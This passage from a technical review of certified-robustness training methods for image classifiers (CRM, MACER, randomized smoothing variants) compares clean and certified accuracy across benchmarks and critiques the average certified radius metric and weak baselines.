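| | GloRo | 92.9 | 50.1 |
| | Local-Lip | 96.3 | 55.8 |
| | CRM | 96.3 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | Standard | 87.5 | 0 |
| | GloRo | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| | Local-Lip (best version) | 77.4 | 60.7 |
| | LipConvnet-15 | 76.4 | 63.0 |
| | AOL (medium) | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| | CRM | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.14 | Standard | 35.9 | 0 |
| | GloRo | 35.5 | 22.4 |
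| | Local-Lip (best version) | 36.9 | 23.4 |
| | CRM | 24.0 | 18.0 |

CRM has the highest certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, it is 13 points behind Local-Lip in clean accuracy and 5 points behind in certified accuracy, though Fazlyab and colleagues describe it as on par with the state of the art.

### Does the cost persist without votes?

CRM has no votes to approximate, yet on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy is almost 13 points below standard training, for a certified radius of only 0.14. Varying the weight λ with the other settings fixed shows where the loss occurs. The column for attacked images gives accuracy under projected gradient descent at the same radius:

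| λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2 | 73.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 82.9 | 73.6 | 0 |
| 15 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 62.7 |
| 50 | 67.3 | 64.9 | 59.7 |

Between λ = 5 and λ = 15, clean accuracy drops by 8 points and certified accuracy rises from 0 to 64%, while accuracy on attacked images hardly changes. This suggests that the larger λ mainly makes robustness easier to prove, rather than making the network more robust. But the attack may have been too weak to reveal a difference in robustness. It took 100 steps of size 0.001, and if that is the l2 length of a step, it never reached the edge of the allowed region.

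Beyond λ = 15, a stronger radius term lowers even the certified accuracy. Raising the threshold r₀ has a similar effect. Going from 0.15 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 66.8%, while certified accuracy peaked at 64.2% with r₀ = 0.2. Rewarding radii well beyond the target radius therefore lowered clean accuracy without improving certified accuracy at the target.

Part of the loss of clean accuracy comes from using a loose surrogate. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained with the simple Lipschitz bound instead of the tighter one, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.8% to 62.3% and certified accuracy from 64.2% to 54.7%. A loose bound underestimates every radius, so training has to flatten the network more than necessary. Replacing the smooth minimum with the exact one raised clean accuracy to 78.3% and lowered certified accuracy to 62.6%, but that experiment also changed the shape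 of the radius term, so the smooth minimum may not be responsible for the difference.

CRM can also fail in the same way as consistency regularization. On MNIST with t = 0.1 and λ = 1,500, its clean accuracy, its accuracy on attacked images and its certified accuracy were all 11.35%, the share of 1s in the test set. Training had to omit the radius term for the first epoch on MNIST and the first ten epochs on the other datasets, or the network learned poorly or not at all.

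The best version of Local-Lip is slightly more accurate than standard training on Tiny-ImageNet, an apparent exception, but the standard figure of 35.9% is a weak baseline. CRM reached a clean accuracy of 41.2% on that dataset with λ = 100, a weight too small to certify anything. Certification therefore probably reduces clean accuracy by more than the table shows.

### Other margin losses for Lipschitz networks

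*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which limits their steepness, can be as accurate as ordinary networks and can fit arbitrarily difficult boundaries. Dividing a classifier's outputs by a constant makes it less steep without changing any label, so the limit alone doesn't prevent a network from producing any particular labelling. It does limit how far the correct label's score can lead the others, and Béthune and colleagues find that the settings of the loss control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

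The softmax temperature, 1/β, is one such setting. If the correct label leads by 0.5 in a two-class problem, the cross-entropy is 0.007 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.47 at a temperature of 1. Widening the lead therefore barely reduces the loss at the low temperature but still reduces it substantially at the high one. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that, as expected, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but cause a larger drop in clean accuracy. MACER shows the same trade-off, but the certificates for these networks involve no noise.

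*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives a theoretical reason by proving a lower bound on a margin loss, which counts an image as fully correct only if its label leads by a set amount. The bound rises as the functions a network can represent become less complex, and a small Lipschitz constant limits that complexity. This is compatible with the 2021 result, because fitting the labels with a tiny lead is easier than fitting them with a wide one. Geometry also sets a limit, because the certified radii of two images with different labels can't add up to more than the distance between the images.

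If a network can't give every image a large margin, the loss has to determine which images get one. The logit annealing loss proposed in the same 2025 paper reduces the reward for images whose margin is already well above the target. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, this redirects capacity from images that are already certified to the rest. MACER's threshold γ could in principle do the same, but its default value is too high to have much effect.

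## What the benchmarks show about clean accuracy

For classifiers that rely on smoothing, published figures disagree about whether a radius surrogate costs any clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues report that MACER has higher clean accuracy than the Gaussian-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.25, about the same at σ = 0.5 and slightly lower at σ = 1.0. Sun and colleagues find MACER behind Gaussian training at all three noise levels. The table gives clean accuracy in %:

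| σ | Gaussian, MACER paper (2020) | MACER, same paper | Gaussian, re-evaluation (2025) | MACER, re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 81 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 66 | 68.7 | 64.7 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 45 | 51.5 | 39.5 |

Both papers use a 110-layer residual network and the same certification procedure. From the 2020 paper to the 2025 paper, MACER's clean accuracy falls by 2.3, 1.3 and 5.5 points, while that of Gaussian training rises by 6.3, 3.7 and 4.5. The stronger baseline therefore accounts for almost three quarters of the reversal at the two lower noise levels and a little under half at σ = 1.0.

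### A weak baseline

Each training step used one noisy copy of each image for the 2019 networks and 16 for MACER. MACER also trained for 440 epochs, compared with the 150 that Zhai and colleagues list for Gaussian training. Their comparison therefore changes the number of copies and the length of training as well as the loss.

One run in the MACER appendix separates these effects by setting λ = 0, which removes the radius term and leaves cross-entropy on 16 noisy copies for 440 epochs. Its clean accuracy was 82% at σ = 0.25 and 69% at σ = 0.5, 7 and 4 points above the 2019 networks, which were also trained without a radius term. The main MACER networks were slightly lower, at 81% and 66%.

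Sun and colleagues' baseline, trained with four noisy copies for 150 epochs, gets almost the same result as the λ = 0 run, 81.3% and 68.7%. So most of the benefit of extra copies seems to come from the first few.

MACER's clean accuracy also depends on training length. When Zhai and colleagues cut training to 150 epochs, accuracy fell from 81% to 76% at σ = 0.25 and from 66% to 62% at σ = 0.5. With equal epochs, its lead over the 2019 networks shrinks from six points to one at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 0.5 MACER goes from one point ahead to three points behind, even though it still trains on 16 times as many noisy copies.

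The same problem affects consistency regularization. Jeong and Shin compared it with the one-draw networks and found that it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points at σ = 0.25 and, with λ = 10, by 0.1 points at σ = 1.0. Sun and colleagues compared it with the four-draw baseline and measured losses of 5.5 and 5.8 points. Consistency regularization uses two draws, so the fairest comparison would be with a two-draw baseline, whose clean accuracy would probably fall between those of the other two baselines.

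The 2025 paper includes both baselines for Gaussian training. At σ = 0.5, its main table gives a clean accuracy of 68.7%, while its ablation table gives 65.7%. The ablation row matches Jeong and Shin's one-draw results at every radius. Against the 65.7% baseline, MACER's deficit would be 1.0 point instead of 4.0.

### How λ and γ change clean accuracy

The λ = 0 run belongs to a sweep in which only the trade-off weight changes. Zhai and colleagues kept 16 noise draws, γ = 8 and β = 16 throughout (accuracies in %):

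| λ | Clean, σ = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | ACR | Clean, σ = 0.5 | r = 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 32 | 0.488 | 69 | 6 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 81 | 35 | 0.516 | 68 | 15 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 81 | 36 | 0.523 | 70 | 18 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 82 | 41 | 0.540 | 66 | 19 | 0.726 |
| 8 | 80 | 43 | 0.550 | 62 | 21 | 0.700 |
| 16 | 78 | 46 | 0.550 | 60 | 21 | 0.711 |

Raising λ from 0 to 16 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points at σ = 0.25 and by 9 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, λ = 2 triples certified accuracy at radius 1.5 and achieves over 90% of the largest gain in ACR, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Raising λ from 4 to 16 lowers clean accuracy by 6 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.5 by 2 points. At σ = 0.25, λ = 4 also has little effect on clean accuracy. On this benchmark, a moderate radius term seems to reduce clean accuracy very little, and much of the published loss comes from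 using a stronger one.

The hinge threshold γ sets how large a soft radius training still rewards. The second column below converts it into that radius. All rows use λ = 12:

| γ | Reward stops at | Clean, σ = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | ACR | Clean, σ = 0.5 | r = 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1σ | 82 | 26 | 0.455 | 70 | 6 | 0.549 |
| 4 | 2σ | 83 | 35 | 0.521 | 68 | 15 | 0.676 |
| 6 | 3σ | 80 | 40 | 0.539 | 65 | 20 | 0.706 |
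| 8 | 4σ | 81 | 43 | 0.556 | 60 | 23 | 0.712 |
| 10 | 5σ | 78 | 44 | 0.543 | 58 | 24 | 0.707 |
| 12 | 6σ | 76 | 42 | 0.534 | 56 | 26 | 0.712 |
| 14 | 7σ | 76 | 44 | 0.536 | 51 | 22 | 0.634 |
| 16 | 8σ | 75 | 44 | 0.534 | 57 | 24 | 0.695 |

Over the ranges Zhai and colleagues tried, γ seems to affect clean accuracy more than λ does, although they describe γ as a trade-off parameter with a weaker effect than λ. Clean accuracy varies by 8 points across the γ sweep at σ = 0.25 and by 19 at σ = 0.5, compared with 4 and 10 across the λ sweep.

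There is little reason to set γ above 8. Raising it from 8 to 12 lowers clean accuracy by 4 or 5 points and leaves the ACR the same or lower. Certification never returns a radius above about 3.8σ, so the extra reward from a larger γ goes to soft radii too large to be certified. At γ = 12 and above, the hinge also acts too late to stop an average probability from rounding to 1 in single precision, which may be why the results at γ = 14 and γ = 16 are erratic.

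A very low threshold γ can reduce certified accuracy at larger radii. With γ = 2 at σ = 0.25, training rewards no radius beyond 0.25, and certified accuracy at radius 0.75 is 26%, compared with 32% without the radius term. A threshold of 4 avoids this drop and keeps clean accuracy at 83% for σ = 0.25 and 68% for σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, its results nearly match those of λ = 1 with γ = 8, so lowering the threshold and lowering the weight λ seem to have much the same effect.

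Neither sweep covers σ = 1.0, where MACER loses the most clean accuracy. The default settings there give the gap ξ a weight of 6.0, compared with 1.0 at σ = 0.5. A smaller weight might recover much of the lost accuracy.

### Five hundred test images

An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 images, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points at 80% accuracy and 2.2 points at 45%. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would reduce these errors to about 0.4 and 0.5 points.

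Jeong and Shin certified the released MACER networks on the full test set of 10,000 images and got lower figures than the MACER paper. They traced the difference to the official code, which by default tests 500 contiguous images. On the full set, clean accuracy was 79.5%, 64.2% and 41.4% at the three noise levels, instead of 81%, 66% and 45%. ACR was also lower, at 0.531 instead of 0.556 for σ = 0.25 and 0.744 instead of 0.792 for σ = 1.0.

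Each drop in clean accuracy is less than two standard errors, so an unlucky choice of images could explain it. The Gaussian-trained networks moved slightly the other way, to 76.6%, 65.7% and 47.2%, which widened the effect on the comparison. The next table shows MACER's clean accuracy minus that of the baseline, in points:

| Baseline and test images | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
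| One draw, figures in the MACER paper | +6 | +1 | −2 |
| One draw, full test set | +2.9 | −1.5 | −5.8 |
| Four draws, 2025 re-evaluation | −2.6 | −4.0 | −12.0 |
| 16 draws, MACER's λ = 0 run | −1 | −3 | not run |

The 2025 figures can't come from 500 images, because each image would then count for 0.2 points and 81.3% would be impossible.

The λ and γ sweeps probably use 500 images, but comparisons within them are more reliable than the standard error of a single accuracy figure suggests, because every network is tested on the same images. If exactly one of two networks is correct on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.4 points. The 9-point drop between λ = 0 and λ = 16 at σ = 0.5 is far too large to be chance, but the 1-point gap between the λ = 0 run and the main MACER network at σ = 0.25 could easily be chance.

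Retraining adds some variation too. Liu and colleagues trained MACER with its published settings and measured clean accuracy of 79.4%, 63.4% and 42.4% on 500 images for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The 2025 figures also differ from those for the released networks by up to 1.9 points, so they probably come from retrained networks. In all three sets of results, MACER's clean accuracy is about 79% for σ = 0.25, 64% for σ = 0.5 and 40 to 42% for σ = 1.0. Sun and colleagues trained their own method with three random seeds, and its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 points. They don't report this figure for MACER, but a spread of that size would be too small to explain the gaps between MACER and the four-draw baseline.

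The deficit also appears on shallower networks. At σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin found that MACER lowered clean accuracy from 67.0% to 63.0% on a 20-layer residual network and from 65.0% to 62.0% on DenseNet-40, a 40-layer network with denser connections. Both comparisons used the weaker one-draw form of Gaussian training as the baseline.

### All methods on CIFAR-10

The 2025 re-evaluation also covers two newer methods, SmoothMix and CAT-RS. SmoothMix (2021) calibrates the confidence of the smoothed classifier. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) introduced CAT-RS, which adjusts the loss to the share of an image's noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. When that share is low, training tends to leave out the hardest copies, and when the network classifies every copy correctly, training searches for noise that makes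 the image harder to classify.

The last row for each noise level is a variant of Gaussian training that Sun and colleagues designed to favour easy images. The columns after clean accuracy give certified accuracy at each radius, in %:

| σ | Method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
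| | MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.529 |
| | SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| | Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.547 |
| | SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.543 |
| | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| | Easy-image variant | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 | 0.562 |
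| | MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0 | 0.680 |
| | SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0 | 0.684 |
| | Consistency | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0 | 0.716 |
| | SmoothMix | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 0 | 0.738 |
| | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0.757 |
| | Easy-image variant | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0 | 0.760 |
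| 1.0 | Gaussian | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 0.534 |
| | MACER | 39.5 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 0.760 |
| | SmoothAdv | 43.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 0.790 |
| | Consistency | 45.7 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 0.757 |
| | SmoothMix | 42.4 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 0.788 |
| | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 0.815 |
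| | Easy-image variant | 42.0 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 0.844 |

Gaussian training has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest ACR at every noise level. Among the other methods, MACER has the highest clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and the lowest at σ = 1.0. Liu and colleagues found the same when they compared MACER with SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and consistency regularization, so MACER's low clean accuracy at σ = 1.0 isn't due to chance in one training run.

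At σ = 0.5, methods with a higher ACR mostly have lower clean accuracy, as one would expect of a trade-off. At σ = 1.0, however, CAT-RS has a clean accuracy 3.7 points higher than MACER's and also certifies more images at every radius in the table. The trade-off therefore does not explain all of MACER's 12-point loss in clean accuracy at this noise level.

### Where MACER overtakes Gaussian training

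Certified accuracy falls more slowly with radius for MACER than for Gaussian training, so the two curves cross. A straight line between the nearest measured radii gives an approximate crossing point:

| σ | MACER still behind | MACER ahead | Approximate crossing | Crossing in units of σ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | r = 0 (by 2.6 points) | r = 0.25 (by 1.6) | 0.15 | 0.62 | 73% |
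| 0.5 | r = 0.25 (by 0.2) | r = 0.5 (by 3.8) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 70% |
| 1.0 | r = 0.5 (by 1.9) | r = 0.75 (by 2.3) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 73% |

The crossing radius grows roughly in proportion to σ, so it corresponds to nearly the same vote share at each σ. Gaussian training produces more images whose correct label wins at least 60% of the noisy votes, while MACER produces more whose correct label wins at least 80%. Similarly, Sun and colleagues find Gaussian training ahead of every other method from a top-class probability of 0.5 up to about 0.65.

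At σ = 1.0, the ACR reflects little of MACER's accuracy loss at small radii. MACER starts 12 points behind in clean accuracy, but the area between the two curves up to their crossing at radius 0.61 is only about 0.04. Beyond that radius MACER gains about 0.26, so the ACR rises from 0.534 to 0.760.

These comparisons hold σ fixed, but anyone using the method can choose it. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. For the two methods, their figures give (in %):

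| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 |

By this measure MACER trails only at very small radii, and by at most 2.6 points. Radius training can also replace some of the noise. MACER at σ = 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 64.7%, against 51.5% for Gaussian training at σ = 1.0, and it certifies more images at every measured radius up to 1.75. MACER at σ = 0.25 likewise has higher clean accuracy than Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 and certifies more images at every measured radius up to 0.75. The 12-point loss matters mainly for radii near 2 and above, which a network smoothed at σ = 0.5 can't certify.

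### ImageNet

The ImageNet results are much less settled. Zhai and colleagues report that MACER has higher clean accuracy than the 2019 networks at every noise level, but Liu and colleagues got far lower figures when they retrained it with the published settings. Each cell gives clean accuracy in % and then the ACR:

| σ | 2019 networks | MACER, published | MACER, retrained | SmoothAdv, same study as retrained MACER |
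|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 / 0.470 | 68 / 0.544 | 63.2 / 0.438 | 61.5 / 0.519 |
| 0.5 | 57 / 0.720 | 64 / 0.831 | 52.6 / 0.628 | 55.6 / 0.801 |
| 1.0 | 44 / 0.863 | 48 / 1.008 | 37.8 / 0.634 | 41.4 / 0.971 |

The retrained networks have clean accuracy about 5, 11 and 10 points below that of the published ones. Even if the two papers tested different sets of 500 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so sampling error can't explain the two larger gaps. The retrained networks also have a lower ACR than the 2019 networks, which never happens on CIFAR-10. That suggests a problem with the retraining, but it doesn't confirm the published figures.

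The published comparison also has a weak baseline. Zhai and colleagues trained MACER on two noisy copies per image for 120 epochs, but they list 90 epochs for Gaussian training, which uses one copy. A λ = 0 run with two copies and 120 epochs would show how much of the 7-point lead at σ = 0.5 comes from the radius term. The sweeps by Zhai and colleagues cover only CIFAR-10, and Liu and colleagues did not train a Gaussian baseline. Zhen and colleagues retrained both methods, but their baseline was far below the 2019 results. No matched comparison of MACER and Gaussian training on ImageNet appears to have been published.

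Sun and colleagues leave MACER out of their ImageNet table. The methods they include lose less clean accuracy than they do on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS loses none, and the others are 2 to 4 points below the baseline. At σ = 0.5, the baseline has 57.2% clean accuracy and the others have 53.6% to 55.5%.

The losses may be smaller on ImageNet partly because the baseline is weaker. The paper mentions four noise draws for Gaussian training only on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet ACRs of 0.733 and 0.875 for Gaussian training are identical to those Jeong and Shin published in 2020. The ImageNet baseline was therefore probably trained with one draw. If extra draws help on ImageNet as much as on CIFAR-10, where they added 3 to 5 points, the true ImageNet losses from these methods would be closer to the CIFAR-10 losses.

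### MNIST and SVHN

The MACER paper itself reports clear losses in clean accuracy on other datasets. On SVHN, clean accuracy was 4 to 6 points lower than with Gaussian training. On MNIST, both methods classified 99% of digits correctly at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1.0 clean accuracy was 95% with Gaussian training and 89% with MACER.

Jeong and Shin repeated the MNIST experiment with 90 epochs of training for every method. At σ = 1.0, MACER trained successfully only after they reduced λ from 16 to 6. With λ = 6, its clean accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 96.4% for Gaussian training. On 10,000 test images, this 4.4-point gap is much larger than sampling error would explain.

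The repeat also reversed the result for the radius. In the MACER paper, MACER raised the ACR at σ = 1.0 from 1.417 to 1.520. Jeong and Shin measured 1.618 for Gaussian training and 1.595 for MACER, averaged over five random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.005. Both results were higher than in the MACER paper, but the baseline improved more. MACER certified more digits than Gaussian training only at radii of about 1.75 and above, nearly three times the crossing radius on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level.

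## Why radius objectives can lose hard images

On CIFAR-10, every method with a robustness objective in the 2025 re-evaluation had lower clean accuracy than Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues argue that methods judged by ACR improve the images a network already classifies well and neglect the hard ones. A calculation shows how a radius term could have this effect, but their ablation only partly supports this explanation.

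### Where the gradient goes

The calculation assumes two classes, β = 1 and identical outputs on every noisy copy. Let d be the correct label's output minus the other label's output. The correct label then has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which rises at a rate of p(1 − p) as d increases. Per unit of d, cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1 − p, and Φ⁻¹(p) rises at a rate of

p(1 − p) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

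| p | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of Φ⁻¹(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.30 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logit falls by a factor of 500, while the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) only halves. Cross-entropy therefore gives almost no gradient for an image once p reaches 0.99, but a radius term still gives more than half the gradient it gives at the decision boundary.

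Zhai and colleagues apply MACER's radius term only to images that the soft smoothed classifier already gets right, so the term doesn't push misclassified images. A radius term could in principle push them as hard as correctly classified ones, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9.

If six of ten images have a correct-label probability of 0.99 and the other four are misclassified at 0.3, the six easy images account for 2% of the total slope under cross-entropy alone. Adding MACER's radius term with a weight λσ/2 of 1, the default for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, raises their share to 62%. The default β of 16 shifts the balance further toward correctly classified images. A barely correct image then gets a slope of about 20 from the radius term, while a misclassified image never gets more than 1 from cross-entropy. However, if the outputs are identical on all noisy copies, the barely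 correct image also reaches the hinge much sooner.

These slopes are taken with respect to the network's outputs, but training updates the weights, which all images share, so a step that helps an easy image may help a hard one too. In the λ sweep by Zhai and colleagues, λ = 2 at σ = 0.5 did not measurably reduce clean accuracy, although in the ten-image example it would give the easy images 45% of the total slope at β = 1. Shifting the gradient towards easy images is therefore not enough on its own to lose hard ones.

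### The case against the average radius

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that ignores its input can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Suppose it always returns the most common label. With K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the images, and all its votes agree, so each of those images gets the largest radius that certification with N samples allows. Its ACR is at least

(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

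which grows without limit as N increases. But it grows very slowly. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, this classifier has an ACR of about 0.38 with the usual 100,000 samples. Matching the 0.534 of Gaussian training would take about 150 million samples per image. The theorem exposes a flaw in the metric, but a constant classifier would not win a CIFAR-10 comparison in practice.

Their toy example shows that a ranking by ACR can depend on the number of samples. It has two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always returns the same label, and the other has a correct-label probability of 0.9 on every image. The ACRs in the first three rows are theirs, and the last row extends the calculation to the usual sample size:

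| Samples (N) | Constant classifier | 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier has a higher ACR than the other classifier at every sample size above 200, even though its clean accuracy is 50% and the other's is 100%. The example depends on having only two classes. With ten, the constant classifier's ACR at 100,000 samples would be 0.38, far below the other's 1.26.

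Their other theoretical argument is that the certified radius is over 1,000 times as sensitive to p_A near 1 as near 0.5. That factor depends on measuring improvement in p_A rather than in distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, moving the boundary 0.1 further away adds 0.1 to the radius of any correctly classified image, easy or hard. By that measure, ACR gives equal weight to all correctly classified images and is biased against misclassified ones, which add nothing until they cross the boundary. Sun and colleagues also caution that the larger contribution of easy images to ACR doesn't make their p_A easier to raise.

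ACR has nevertheless influenced research on smoothing. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customized the base model and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

They also concede that the gains at large radii are real and that the field has made progress. A certificate at radius 2.0 is just as valid if training neglected other images to achieve it. They object to reporting a single number that doesn't show this neglect.

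### Signs of neglect in trained networks

Sun and colleagues compared how the probability of the correct label is distributed over the CIFAR-10 test images. At each noise level, the newer methods produce more images with a probability near 1 than Gaussian training does, but also more with a probability near 0, where the network mislabels almost every noisy copy. The newer methods seem to make the votes on each image more unanimous, even when those votes are wrong. The same pattern appears on ImageNet. This could badly affect a user, as in their example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but consistently fails to learn some difficult faces.

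They also measured the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, in networks already trained at σ = 0.5. They averaged its length separately over easy images, with a probability above 0.5, and hard images, with one below 0.5. The table adds clean accuracy from their main results:

| Method | Easy images | Hard images | Ratio, easy to hard | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
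| Gaussian training | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 | 68.7 |
| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 | 64.1 |
| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 | 60.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 65.3 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 | 62.3 |

Gaussian training has both the lowest ratio and the highest clean accuracy, as the neglect explanation predicts. Among the other four methods, the ratio is a poor predictor of clean accuracy. SmoothMix and SmoothAdv have nearly the same ratio, but their clean accuracy differs by almost five points. CAT-RS has by far the highest ratio, yet its clean accuracy is higher than SmoothMix's.

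The gradient lengths are from the end of training and don't capture direction, so they can't show whether gradients from easy images opposed those from hard ones. The comparison also leaves out MACER. The slope calculation suggests that MACER's ratio would be well above that of Gaussian training, but this is only a prediction.

### What happens when training discards hard images

To test whether focusing on easy images could reproduce the progress in ACR, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10 they take effect at epoch 60 or 70 of 150:

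- **Discarding.** They estimate each training image's correct-label probability from 100 noisy copies and drop the image for good if it is below 0.5 (at σ = 0.25) or 0.4 (at the higher noise levels). This keeps 91%, 80% and 58% of the images at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.
- **Reweighting.** Every ten epochs they estimate a certified radius from 16 noisy copies and sample images with a larger radius more often. The effect is mild, because even 16 correct votes only raise an image's weight to about 1.6 times the minimum.
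- **Adversarial noise.** If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, they change the direction of the noise, but not its length, in a few gradient steps until the network makes a mistake or the steps run out. Copies that the network already misclassifies stay as they are.

Together, the three changes make up the easy-image variant that had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where they left out the reweighting, the other two recovered between 85% and 97% of the ACR gain of the best method. Favouring easy images can therefore reproduce most of the progress in ACR. Whether it also explains the loss of clean accuracy depends on the separate effects of the changes. The table gives clean accuracy in %, then ACR:

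| Changes to Gaussian training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 / 0.486 | 68.7 / 0.562 | 51.5 / 0.534 |
| Discarding | 81.2 / 0.515 | 68.4 / 0.627 | 46.8 / 0.665 |
| Reweighting | 81.3 / 0.512 | 68.1 / 0.662 | 49.9 / 0.695 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.7 / 0.537 | 63.4 / 0.701 | 47.3 / 0.690 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 81.1 / 0.523 | 68.5 / 0.672 | 48.8 / 0.736 |
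| Discarding and adversarial noise | 77.4 / 0.550 | 63.4 / 0.731 | 47.0 / 0.771 |
| Reweighting and adversarial noise | 75.0 / 0.554 | 56.1 / 0.741 | 39.7 / 0.818 |
| All three | 76.6 / 0.564 | 59.3 / 0.760 | 42.0 / 0.844 |

At σ = 0.5, discarding hard images lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points relative to the four-draw baseline in the paper's main table. That baseline is the right comparison because the modified versions also use four noise draws. Compared with the one-draw baseline in the ablation, discarding hard images would appear to raise clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

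Discarding is the most extreme form of neglect, since the network never trains on those images again. At the two lower noise levels, it has almost no effect on clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy at every positive radius. At σ = 0.25, for example, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises from 50.0% to 53.7%. Images that the network still gets wrong after 60 or 70 epochs apparently contribute little to test accuracy from then on. At σ = 1.0, where discarding removes 42% of the training set, clean accuracy falls by 4.7 points, so neglect can reduce clean accuracy when it affects enough images.

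Adversarial noise lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points at every noise level. It gives easy images much larger gradients, and in this respect it resembles MACER's radius term more than discarding does. It keeps every hard image and doesn't alter the copies that the network misclassifies. MACER also keeps every image, since cross-entropy still applies to all of them.

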